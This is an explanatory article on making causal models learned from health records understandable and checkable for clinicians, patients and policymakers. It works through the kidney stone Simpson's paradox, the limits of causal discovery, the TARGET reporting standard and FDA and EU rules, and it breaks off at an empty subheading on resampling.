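# Making causal models learned from health records understandable to clinicians and patients

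## What a causal model learned from health records is, and why its users cannot easily check it

A causal model describes what causes what, so it can be used to work out what would happen if, say, a doctor prescribed a different drug or operated earlier. Researchers write software that learns such models from health records, which include the diagnoses, drugs, test results, notes and dates that hospitals and clinics store during care. The surest way to find out whether a treatment works is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets it, but many trials would be unethical or take too long, and records of past patients are already available. However, the factors that led doctors to choose a treatment also affect how patients fare. Software can try to separate the effect of the treatment from the effects of those factors, but the clinicians, patients and policymakers who have to act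 on its output usually cannot tell whether it succeeded.

### Seven hundred kidney stone patients

One study of kidney stones is small enough to check by hand. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) reported on 350 patients who had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, an operation through a small puncture (treatment B). Treatment counted as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. A succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and B in 289 (83%). B cost the health service about half as much.

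Sorting the same patients by the size of their stones changes the picture.

| | A: open surgery | B: keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All 700 patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Treatment A did better than B for both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Large stones are harder to clear with either operation, and 263 of A's 350 patients had them, compared with 80 of B's. The doctors knew how big the stones were and, as *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) explains, gave the less invasive treatment to the milder cases. B's overall success rate is high partly because its patients were easier to treat.

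A causal graph makes this visible. It is a causal model drawn as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, so that nobody can follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. Here it needs three variables:

```
            stone size
            /        \
           v          v
     treatment ---> success
```

Stone size has an arrow into treatment, because doctors considered it when choosing, and an arrow into success, because large stones are harder to clear. It is therefore a confounder, meaning that it affects both which treatment patients get and how they fare, and so distorts a simple comparison of the treatments.

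The remedy is adjustment, which means comparing like with like on the confounders that someone recorded. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, work through it on these data. The question they put is what the success rate would have been if all 700 patients had received A, and what it would have been if all 700 had received B. Of the 700, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so each treatment's two success rates get those weights:

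- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

A's deficit of 4.6 points has become a lead of 5.4. (Zhang and colleagues get 83.2% and 78.2% because they round the four success rates before multiplying.) The plain comparison differs only in how it weights the same four success rates. It weights A's rates by the mix of patients who got A, a quarter of whom had small stones, and B's rates by the mix who got B, three quarters of whom had small stones.

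In the notation that Zhang and colleagues use, the plain figure is the probability of success *given* treatment A, and the adjusted figure is the probability of success given *do*(A), meaning that everybody is assigned A. Assigning treatment this way deletes the arrow from stone size to treatment on the graph, because size no longer affects who gets which treatment. A randomised trial actually removes this influence and every other influence on treatment, while adjustment estimates the effect of removing only the influence of confounders in the data.

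The 5.4 points are an estimate of the treatment effect, the difference in outcome caused by the treatment itself. If all 700 patients had received A, about 38 more would have been treated successfully than if all had received B. A hospital that relied on the raw totals and moved everyone to B would have expected a success rate of 82.6% and got about 77.9%. The estimate doesn't settle which operation to choose, because it covers only stone clearance, and open surgery is more invasive and more expensive. The 1986 study favoured a third method, shock waves that break up the stones from outside the body, which succeeded in 92% of 328 patients. That rate may also depend on which stones the doctors chose to treat with shock waves.

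### A graph or a number

People often use "the model" for two different things that software can learn from health records. One is a learned causal graph, which an algorithm draws after testing which variables stay associated when others are held fixed. The other is an estimated treatment effect, such as "+5.4 points for A", which the software may calculate by matching similar patients or by reweighting them as described above.

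The graph and the number need different checks. Clinicians and patients can check the graph for wrong arrows, reversed arrows and missing variables, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the effect. The drawing above would look the same if A were far worse than B. The number gives the size of the effect but not how it was calculated. Someone who sees only "+5.4 points" on a screen can't tell that the calculation adjusted for stone size, or that the sign would flip without that adjustment. The number is also an average. A's lead is 6.4 points for small stones and 4.3 for large ones, so a hospital that sees mostly large stones should expect a lead near 4.3.

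Both products differ from a prediction, though all three can come from the same records and look alike on a screen. A model that only predicts takes some facts about a patient and returns the likely outcome if nothing about the patient's care is changed. Given only the fact that a patient in the 1986 data had treatment B, such a model would put the chance of success at 83%. That is correct as a prediction but wrong as advice to choose B. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives a starker example. An earlier hospital stay may help to predict which heart failure patients will die within five years, but nobody would conclude that hospitals should stop admitting them.

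Anyone can check a predictive model by hiding some patients' outcomes, having the model predict them, and counting how many it gets right. Nobody can check a causal estimate this way, because each kidney patient had only one operation, and no record shows what result the other would have produced. Zhang and colleagues call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can measure how accurate a causal estimate from such data is, even when the hospital recorded every variable perfectly. A vendor who reports that a product is "94% accurate" is therefore describing its predictions, even if the product is marketed as causal.

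### What stands in the way of checking

Three things prevent users of a real system from checking it by hand, as they could the kidney stone calculation: the size of the model, the hidden workings of the algorithm, and assumptions that no data can test. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a product can fix one without fixing the others.

The most obvious difficulty is the graph's size. Three variables form three pairs that an arrow might join, a thousand variables form 499,500, and the roughly 70,000 diagnosis codes of ICD-10, the standard classification of diseases, form about 2.4 billion. Most pairs will have no arrow, but if only one in a thousand did, the thousand-variable graph would still have about 500 arrows. *Visual Analytics for Causal Reasoning from Real-World Health Data* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2025) uses the word "hairball" for a drawing with so many crossing lines that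 no one can follow a path through it. Even if every arrow were right, a cardiologist would have no practical way to find the few that concern her patient.

Even a small result can come from an algorithm whose working outsiders cannot follow. Stone size divided the 700 patients into two groups, each with plenty of patients on both treatments. Ten yes-or-no confounders would divide them into 1,024 groups, more than the number of patients, and twenty would make over a million. Simple weighting then no longer works, because most groups are empty or contain patients on only one treatment. The software has to fit a statistical formula that uses similar patients to fill the gaps, and the user can no longer repeat the calculation.

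Complaints that statistical adjustment is hard for clinicians to follow go back at least to the 1990s. After Steven Julious and Mark Mullee used the kidney stone data to explain Simpson's paradox to doctors, Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, replied with a letter that the *BMJ* headed "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians". Multiple regression is one of the more readable ways to adjust for several factors at once, because it gives each factor a single coefficient. Many current methods don't produce such a compact summary.

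Hidden steps can also do harm, because some of them are causal decisions. Hernán and colleagues describe an analysis of a large health records database for the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so software that chooses adjustment variables by association will include it. But smoking itself lowers birthweight, so birthweight is part of the harm rather than a confounder. After that adjustment, smoking looks protective because, among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often. The usual explanation is that a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be small for some more serious reason. An obstetrician could easily spot the mistake in the list of adjustment variables, but not from the final estimate alone.

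That leaves the assumptions, where openness helps least, because here the builder cannot check the model either. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, put the rule this way: "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational data cannot test. The kidney stone table contains such an assumption, and it is easy to miss. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) brings it out by keeping every number and changing the story. Suppose the two rows were not small and large stones but patients without and with an infection after the operation, and suppose the choice of operation affected the risk of infection. The graph would now run from treatment to infection and from infection to success:

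```
     treatment ---> infection ---> success
          \                          ^
           \________________________/
```

In this version, 270 of B's 350 patients escaped infection and only 87 of A's did, which would be a real advantage of B. Comparing only patients with the same infection status would ignore that advantage, so the right comparison would be the overall one, which puts B ahead by 4.6 points. The same table therefore supports A under one graph and B under the other, and nothing in the table can show which graph is true. People know that the first graph is right for kidney stones because they know that a stone's size is set before treatment.

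The chief assumption of this kind is that every confounder was recorded. In *Confounding*, the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou retells the kidney stone case and suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may be an unrecorded confounder. It could easily have influenced the choice of operation, and it would certainly influence the result. Bottou says we have no way to know whether accounting for it would reverse the conclusion a second time.

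Dai and Wang (2025) prove in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* that, for any number of additional factors, there are possible data in which the treatment that looks better changes each time another factor is taken into account. In their worked example, one treatment leads another by 80% to 60%. When one factor splits the patients into two groups, the same treatment trails in both, by 20% to 35% and by 89% to 94%. A second factor makes four groups, and the treatment leads in all of them. A third makes eight groups, and it trails in all of them.

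Dai and Wang chose those numbers to make the point, and their proof doesn't show how often real records behave like this. The 2017 paper gives a rough idea, using randomly generated causal models with a single confounder. The plain association pointed the wrong way in about 12% of them. That figure depends on how the random models are drawn, as the paper acknowledges, so it is safest to conclude only that such reversals are uncommon but far from negligible. In about half of the models, the association had the right direction but overstated the effect.

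More data would not help, because seventy million kidney patients in the same proportions would give the same table, with the same two readings. Pearl notes that the influence of ordinary statistical assumptions usually fades as the sample grows, while that of causal assumptions does not. Nor does it help to have an algorithm learn the graph instead of asking an expert to draw it. This approach, called causal discovery, has its own untestable assumption, which Pearl calls faithfulness or stability. This is roughly the assumption that causes do not cancel each other so exactly that they leave no trace in the data. A good thermostat violates it. The furnace works harder on cold days and the room stays at the same temperature, so a record of the furnace's output and the room's temperature would suggest that the furnace has no effect on the room. A doctor who adjusts a dose skilfully enough to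 hold a patient's blood pressure steady could leave the same kind of record.

People can judge an untestable assumption if someone has written it down. Hernán and colleagues point out that a human expert can name a factor that should be in the analysis even when the database has no column for it. The expert can then run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far such a factor could shift the result. Software that works only from associations in the data will not flag a variable that is missing from the data.

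### A call for transparent causal modelling

In a position paper for a workshop on visual analytics in healthcare, Wang and colleagues plot the kidney stone data as an ordinary bar chart. Treatment B's bar is taller than A's, so a decision maker could understandably read the chart as support for B. A causal graph should prevent this misreading, but they argue that a complete graph of a typical clinical dataset would be impractical to compute and too tangled to be of much use to a patient or clinician.

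They also criticize the alternatives. Charts that compare similar patients side by side spare the user from reading the graph, but the steps and assumptions behind them often remain unclear to clinical users. Charts that show events in time order can also mislead. For example, one might show that patients on a new therapy returned to hospital less often, but omit that doctors had given the therapy only to healthier people.

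Wang and colleagues instead want tools that let users build the causal model interactively, see how particular variables affect it, and understand the trade-offs that the statistical method made. They also imagine software that suggests causal links for clinicians and other users to confirm, reject or prune, with people supplying the direction and context that the data lack. They say they do not want an automatic finder of causes to replace the experts.

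All of this is a proposal for research. Wang and colleagues report no experiments and did not test any tool with clinicians or patients. Even their claim that a hairball graph "could possibly be" incomprehensible to general users is a conjecture. It is plausible, but they did not measure how many arrows are too many, or whether people make better decisions when they can see the model at work.

The remedies they propose would also help with some obstacles more than others. A good interactive drawing can make a crowded graph less cluttered, and showing an algorithm's steps can make it easier to follow. For an unrecorded confounder, such a tool can at most let a urologist add "surgeon's experience" to the graph, with arrows to treatment and to success. The records would still hold no values for it, so nobody could correct the 5.4 points, but anyone who looked at the graph would see that the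 figure was calculated as if surgeon's experience did not affect both treatment and success.

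## Listing what clinicians, patients and policymakers must be able to check

Anyone building or buying a causal model should first write down who will use it, for which decision, and what they must be able to find out before acting on it. A urologist choosing an operation for one patient and a health service deciding which operation to fund may both look at the 5.4-point lead for open surgery, but they need different facts to judge it.

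The decision belongs on the list because a model that suits one decision can mislead in another. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return or spread in patients who have finished curative treatment. Another team used it to guide the choice of the main treatment and got inadequate recommendations.

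Readers also need to know which alternative a causal model compares a treatment with. The 5.4 points are open surgery's advantage over the keyhole operation, and they don't show how open surgery compares with shock waves or with waiting.

### What clinicians have asked for

In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital in China on a tool for explaining predictions of complications after surgery. They interviewed each clinician for an hour over a rough mock-up, spent three months building a prototype, and then watched three of the six use it while thinking aloud.

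All six wanted the tool to group related inputs, to show a normal range beside unfamiliar figures such as the trend in heart rate, and to link each input to the original record. One said finding the record by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. The two chief physicians preferred to read the record and form their own view before looking at the model's prediction. They also wanted to change an abnormal value and see what happened to the prediction.

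When a user lowers a child's heart rate in a predictive model, the result shows only how the prediction changes. The user could easily mistake this for what would happen if a doctor lowered the heart rate. The builder of a causal model has to make clear which of the two a "what if" button shows.

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. They showed everyone three standard ways of documenting a model, none of which was enough alone. Each was filled in for the same Bayesian network, a graph of variables joined by arrows with probabilities attached. The arrows may or may not stand for causes. Clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom it excluded, so that they could compare those patients with their own. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse, and a short summary inside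 their usual software with more detail available.

They also struggled with the AUC, a common accuracy score. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. Like any accuracy figure, it measures only prediction, so it is not enough for checking a causal model.

Eight of the 26 clinicians invited to the study took part. All of them came from academic or specialist centres, so a family doctor may want something else. The researchers stopped at a fixed number rather than continuing until they heard nothing new. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* is a further analysis of the same 16 interviews, so it adds no new participants.

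In another interview study, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six of the nurses and doctors linked the need for an explanation to how complex the patient and the decision were. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be something else. Two participants thought junior staff needed explanations more. Seven wanted explanations that fitted the way they already thought, while four saw value in a plausible explanation that could either support or challenge their view.

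A model's fit with what users already believe is a poor guide to whether it is right, though users understandably want that fit. The raw kidney stone totals would have fitted very well with the views of a surgeon who already favoured the keyhole operation. A specification should therefore cover whether users can find a mistake, as well as whether they like the explanation.

All three sets of interviews were about predictions, alerts or AI tools in general rather than treatment effects, and none included patients. The lists below adapt clinicians' requests to causal models. The patient's list has the least evidence behind it, so a project should test it with patients before relying on it.

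### The questions for each group

A clinician at the bedside has one patient and little time. She should be able to answer these:

- **Does this apply to my patient?** The screen should show where and when the records come from, whom the builder excluded, and how many similar patients had each option. For a large kidney stone, she would see that only 80 such patients had the keyhole operation.
- **What does it compare?** She needs each option in enough detail to carry it out, including the dose, the starting point and what counts as stopping.
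- **What does it leave out?** This means the confounders behind the adjustment, the likely ones that nobody recorded, and any values missing for this patient.
- **When should I not use it?** A warning that appears when she opens the tool for an unsuitable patient will do more than a sentence in a manual.

The patient has to live with the result and may care about outcomes that the model ignores:

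- **What changes if I choose this?** Counts are easier to picture than a difference in percentage points: of 100 people with kidney stones like those in the study, about 83 would have a successful result with open surgery and 78 with the keyhole operation.
- **What else changes?** Pain, scars and time off work, for example, are missing from the kidney stone estimate.
- **How sure is it?** The patient needs the range around the figure, and needs to know that it comes from past records rather than a trial.
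- **Is this about me or about the average?** The most that software can estimate is an effect for people who share some of the patient's recorded features.

The kidney stone data show why the third of those questions matters. By a standard calculation from the 1986 table, the 95% range for open surgery's adjusted lead runs from about 1 point behind to 12 points ahead. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. So chance alone could account for the lead, even if stone size were the only confounder. The range allows only for chance, not for confounders that nobody recorded.

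Policymakers choose for thousands of people at once, and usually have time to ask for documents:

- **Whose records are these?** An insurer's claims, for example, cover the people it insures, who may differ from those the policy will affect.
- **Which assumptions does the result need?** They should get a written list, with an estimate of how far the answer would move if each one failed.
- **Would another analysis agree?** Ideally a different team would try, with different records.

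There is now decent evidence on that last point from target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to have run, then reproduce each part of it as closely as the records allow. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 cases in which researchers had imitated a specific real trial. The emulation's result agreed with the trial's in 84 of them (79%). The results agreed in 54 of the 62 cases where the records allowed a close imitation (87%), and in 30 of the other 44 (68%).

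These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Two results counted as agreeing if chance could explain the difference between them, and an imprecise study passes that test more easily than a precise one. The review also left out imitations of purely hypothetical trials, which made up 446 of the 541 articles it rejected after a full reading. Policymakers mostly turn to records when no trial exists, and then nobody can check for agreement. Only 17 of the 49 articles in the review had a publicly registered protocol. Without one, a reader can't easily rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that came closest to the trial.

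Some mistakes in study design are easy to find once the protocol is public. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias caused by the study's design. A common one is immortal time bias. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people need a second diabetes drug, and 2% of them will die within six months whatever anyone prescribes. Half of the 1,000 plan to start the drug at six months. Ten of those 500 die before they can start, so the records list them as untreated. The drug group now has 490 people and no deaths in those six months, while the untreated group has 510 people and 20 deaths, so the drug appears to save lives even if it is useless. A policymaker who can see when follow-up started for each group can recognise this problem without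 using statistics.

### What the rules require in late 2026

People discussing this kind of transparency most often mention three sets of rules. Only one, a reporting standard for researchers, deals specifically with causal claims.

That standard is TARGET, a 21-item checklist published in September 2025. To develop it, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues started with 44 candidate items, consulted 18 experts from six countries about them, and tested drafts with 108 people (*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*).

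Its core is items 6 and 7. In item 6, researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run: who could enter, which treatments it would compare, how it would assign them, when follow-up would start and end, which outcomes and contrasts matter, what they must assume, and how they would analyse the data. In item 7, they describe what they did with the records for each of those parts. In the kidney stone example, they would describe assigning patients to an operation at random under item 6, and report under item 7 that surgeons chose the operation. They would then have to state which confounders they adjusted for, so a urologist could spot a missing one.

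TARGET applies to only some uses of causal models. It covers studies that estimate treatment effects by explicitly imitating a trial with individual randomisation, parallel groups and adjustment for confounders present at the start. A causal graph learned by an algorithm is outside its scope unless researchers use the graph in such a study. TARGET is a standard for reports rather than software, and no law enforces it. Journals can, and Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that *PLOS Medicine* asks new submissions to follow it. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET to grade a study's quality or risk of bias.

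In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the conditions in guidance last revised on 29 January.

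To meet the fourth condition, the agency recommends that the product or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients. It should list the inputs, and describe in plain language the method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. For each patient, it should also flag any missing information, such as a test result.

The agency's examples are more helpful than its principles. Two concern software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer product passes because it identifies the full study reports, marks the studies that best match the patient and gives the basis of the ranking. The depression product fails because it provides neither the full reports nor the matching studies. A third product, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000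 cases from ten sites, also fails because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the cases or the variables that most influenced the advice.

The agency oversees software that fails a condition as a device, but does not ban it. Software for urgent decisions always fails the fourth condition, because the clinician has no time to review anything. However, the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not settled when a decision counts as urgent. Software that advises patients or their carers directly is a device however much it discloses, although the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of it.

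A causal model that advises doctors falls under this test because of its purpose, whatever method it uses. None of the recommendations for the fourth condition mentions confounders or adjustment, so a vendor could plausibly satisfy them without explaining why a pattern in old records should guide treatment, and buyers have to ask for that explanation themselves.

The European Union's AI Act is also a product law, and its main requirements for medical software have not yet taken effect. Article 13, its transparency rule, requires providers to make high-risk systems clear enough for users to interpret their output. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that most medical AI, including decision support, will count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to inspect it. The main exceptions are simple devices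 that manufacturers may certify themselves.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or education, have until 2 December 2027. A product already on sale by the date that applies to it is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier to a public health service should check whether the 2030 deadline applies.

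One transparency duty, in force since 2 August 2026, requires new chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A causal model with a chat window would have to comply, but the disclosure would not help a patient judge the model's estimate.

The Act has no separate category for causal models. The July regulation added a list of technology codes for the bodies that will inspect high-risk products, and a causal model learned from coded health records would fall under machine learning on structured data, as would a purely predictive model. The dates could change again because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

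### A specification for one model

Most people with type 2 diabetes start on metformin. If their blood sugar stays too high, the doctor usually adds a second drug. Suppose a vendor offers a causal model to help choose between SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine, and sulfonylureas, which make the pancreas release more insulin. Sulfonylureas are older and cheaper. Patients who can afford the newer drug may also eat better and see a doctor sooner, so a plain comparison would probably make it look better than it is.

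Results for heart attacks and strokes need particular caution. In Wang, Tang and colleagues' 29 comparisons of major heart events, the ratio from the records averaged 0.91 times the ratio from the trial (95% range 0.85 to 0.98). If a trial found that a drug cut such events by 10%, a ratio of 0.90, the records would on average suggest a cut of about 18%, because 0.90 × 0.91 is 0.82. A lower ratio for a harmful event makes the drug look better, although the review describes this as underestimating the treatment effect because the ratio is lower. That is why the specification calls for the vendor to reproduce a trial first.

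The thresholds of 200 patients and eight readers in ten are illustrative. A project should fix its own before it sees any results.

| ☐ | Check | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| | **Use** | |
| ☐ | Decision | The first screen names the users (family doctors, their adult patients, the regional drug committee), the decision and both drug classes. |
| ☐ | Limits | It gives a reason instead of an estimate for type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, current insulin use or an emergency. |
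| | **Clinician** | |
| ☐ | Source | One click shows the region, clinics, years, exclusions and number of patients. |
| ☐ | Similar patients | It shows how many patients of similar age, blood sugar and kidney function took each drug, and gives no estimate below 200 on either. |
| ☐ | Comparison | It states the drugs, doses, start date and what counts as stopping. |
| ☐ | Adjustment | It lists every confounder with a reason, including kidney function, heart disease, weight and ability to pay. None dates from after the second drug began. |
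| ☐ | Gaps | It names likely confounders that the records lack, such as diet, and any values missing for this patient. |
| | **Patient** | |
| ☐ | Benefits and harms | For each drug, it gives the number in 1,000 similar people who have a heart attack or stroke within three years, or a severe episode of low blood sugar. |
| ☐ | Certainty | Every figure has a range, and a sentence explains that it comes from past records. |
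| ☐ | Understanding | Eight in ten patients from outside the project can explain the choice and its uncertainty in their own words. |
| | **Policymaker** | |
| ☐ | Protocol | The team published it before the analysis, with TARGET items 6 and 7 complete. |
| ☐ | Clock | Follow-up starts at the same point in care for both groups. |
| ☐ | Assumptions | Each one is in writing, with the strength of unrecorded confounder that would cancel the result. |
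| ☐ | Known answer | The same method, on the same records, reproduces the result of a named randomised trial. |
| ☐ | Second analysis | Another team has run the protocol on other records and published any difference. |
| | **Rules** | |
| ☐ | United States | The vendor explains in writing how a clinician can review the basis of the advice. It uses no continuous glucose monitor readings, which would make it a device, and has a separate regulatory plan for any version that patients use directly. |
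| ☐ | European Union | The vendor states the device class, whether the product is high-risk, and what it will do by 2 August 2028. |

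## Learning a causal graph whose arrows can be traced and challenged

The diabetes specification asks the vendor to list every confounder with a reason. Doctors can write this list, or causal discovery software can learn a graph that suggests one. The result looks the same either way, so a user who wants to dispute an arrow has to know where it came from. Some arrows come from patterns in the records, some from rules the builder imposed, and others only from the builder's choice of one reasonable algorithm over another.

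### Dropping links, then adding arrowheads

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, reviewed 72 medical studies that used causal discovery. In 38 of them, researchers used methods that test which variables stay associated when others are held fixed. The classic example is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It has three steps:

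1. Join every pair of variables with a plain link.
2. For each pair, check whether the association vanishes among patients who are alike on one or more of the other variables. If it does, drop the link.
3. Add arrowheads wherever the remaining pattern allows only one direction.

Suppose a clinic has these invented records of strokes in 1,000 patients:

| | With kidney disease | Without kidney disease |
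|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 3 of 60 (5%) | 27 of 540 (5%) |
| All | 43 of 260 (16.5%) | 67 of 740 (9.1%) |

Patients with kidney disease had nearly twice the stroke rate of the others. Among patients with the same blood pressure, however, kidney disease makes no difference, so the algorithm drops the link between kidney disease and stroke. The other two links survive the same check. Three graphs fit what remains:

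```
kidney disease ---> high blood pressure ---> stroke
kidney disease <--- high blood pressure ---> stroke
kidney disease <--- high blood pressure <--- stroke
```

The top and bottom graphs are chains, and in the middle one high blood pressure is a common cause. All three imply that kidney disease and stroke are associated overall but not among patients with the same blood pressure. Tests of these associations therefore can't tell the graphs apart, however many patients the clinic adds, and PC leaves both links without arrowheads. Dates would rule out the bottom graph if every stroke came after the other two conditions. Medical knowledge can't decide between the other two graphs, because kidney disease raises blood pressure and high blood pressure damages kidneys.

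The choice between the graphs matters for treatment. Preventing all kidney disease would cut strokes from 110 to about 91 per 1,000 patients if the top graph is right, but would prevent no strokes if the middle one is right.

A common effect leaves a different pattern. Suppose that, of another 1,000 patients, 200 have heart failure and 100 have a chest infection. The two illnesses are unrelated, so 20 patients have both. Everyone with either illness is breathless, and nobody else is. Across all 1,000 patients, 10% have an infection whether or not they have heart failure. Among the 280 breathless patients, 10% of those with heart failure have an infection, compared with 100% of those without it, because infection is the only other cause of breathlessness. The two illnesses are unrelated overall but strongly associated when the software holds breathlessness fixed. Neither a chain nor a common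 cause produces that pattern, so the algorithm can point both arrows at breathlessness.

One such discovery can settle the direction of other arrows. Say doctors order X-rays for some breathless patients, and the software has found a direct link between breathlessness and X-rays but none between infection and X-rays. If the arrow ran from X-ray to breathlessness, breathlessness would be a common effect of infection and X-rays, and those two would not be associated overall. They are associated, so the arrow must run from breathlessness to X-ray.

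In the breathlessness example, a clinic that kept records only of breathless patients would find a strong association between two unrelated illnesses. Hospital records carry a similar risk because they always leave out the people who never came. Ferrari, Gargani and colleagues (2022), in *A causal learning framework for the analysis and interpretation of COVID-19*, learned a graph from 265 patients admitted to Pisa University Hospital, 71 of whom died. They found no arrow from sex to death, although other studies had reported that men were at higher risk. Only 32% of the patients were women. The researchers suggest that being female protected people from falling ill enough to need a hospital, an effect that inpatient records can't show.

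Ferrari and colleagues used fast causal inference (FCI), an extension of PC that allows for unrecorded common causes. It can draw a double-headed arrow between two variables to mean that something unrecorded probably affects both. This would be very useful for health records, but FCI runs a great many tests. Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, reports that these tests often lead to missing links, extra links and unreliable directions. Ferrari and colleagues did not trust the directions either, and left clinicians to interpret them.

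A missing arrow should be questioned as much as a doubtful one. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) notes that standard algorithms can fairly easily keep false links rare, but they do this by dropping a link whenever a test finds no association, and with few patients, tests often miss real associations. In the Pisa data, the graph had no link from diabetes, liver disease or dementia to death, even though patients with any of these conditions died at least 2.3 times as often as the average. Ferrari and colleagues attribute the missing links mainly to the small number of patients with these conditions.

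### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods compare entire graphs instead of testing pairs. The software searches for the graph with the highest score, which measures how well the graph fits the records, minus a penalty for having more arrows. Hill climbing, one of the oldest versions, starts with no arrows. It tries every possible addition, removal or reversal of a single arrow, makes the change that raises the score most, and repeats until no change helps. It can stop at a graph that scores higher than every graph one change away but lower than a very different one. Most scoring formulas give a chain and a common cause the same score, so these methods usually can't tell them apart either.

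Trying every graph is rarely possible, since even eight variables allow about 784 billion graphs without loops. David Chickering proved in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (1996) that the search is NP-hard even if no variable may have more than two direct causes. With David Heckerman and Christopher Meek, he proved in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (2004) that it remains NP-hard even with unlimited data. Nobody knows a method that always solves an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Builders therefore accept a good graph that may not be the best, or restrict the search. One program guarantees the highest-scoring graph, but by default only among graphs in which no variable has more than three direct causes.

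### Reading direction from the shape of the data

The LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) family of methods can sometimes tell cause from effect with only two variables. These methods assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an independent random part that does not follow the bell-shaped normal curve. For example, let a coin toss set X to −1 or +1, and let Y be X plus a second toss of −1 or +1. The best prediction of Y from X is X itself, which is off by 1 in either direction, whatever X is. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is half of Y, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or +2 and off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this second error depends on Y, which shows that X is the cause.

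If the random parts were bell-shaped, the errors would look the same in both directions and the clue would disappear. The clue can also mislead if the relationship is curved or if something unrecorded affects both variables. LiNGAM determines the direction of more arrows than PC does, but it relies on more assumptions.

### Health checks in Japan

*Operationalizing Longitudinal Causal Discovery Under Real-World Workflow Constraints* (Okuda, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of LiNGAM to the annual health checks of 107,261 people from 2020 to 2023. One question was what happened to people who completed health guidance, a national programme that mainly targets behaviour and weight. People qualify based on waist size and other risk factors, unless they already take drugs for blood pressure, blood sugar or cholesterol.

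The data had 15 variables for each year. Five were measurements: body mass index (BMI), systolic (upper) and diastolic (lower) blood pressure, long-term blood sugar, and LDL cholesterol. The other ten were guidance, three kinds of drug, three habits (smoking, exercise and alcohol), age, sex, and the number of health checks attended in the three years before the study.

Before the algorithm ran, the researchers ruled out arrows that would conflict with how and when the programme records things:

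- No arrow runs backwards in time, and arrows between years run only from one year to the next.
- None of the other variables affects age or sex.
- Within a year, guidance comes before drugs and habits, which come before the measurements.
- No arrow joins drugs and habits in the same year. Both entries describe the whole period since the last check, so the records can't show which changed first.

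They deliberately left out medical opinions about which measurement affects which. The rules fixed most directions in advance, so the algorithm only had to find directions for the ten pairs formed by the five measurements taken at the same visit.

Anyone can trace an arrow in this graph to a written rule or to the data, and can challenge the rule. For example, the rules forbid an arrow from weight to exercise within a year. A nurse might object that people start exercising because they notice they have gained weight that year, and she can see that the builders excluded this arrow and why.

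#### Resampling and arrow support

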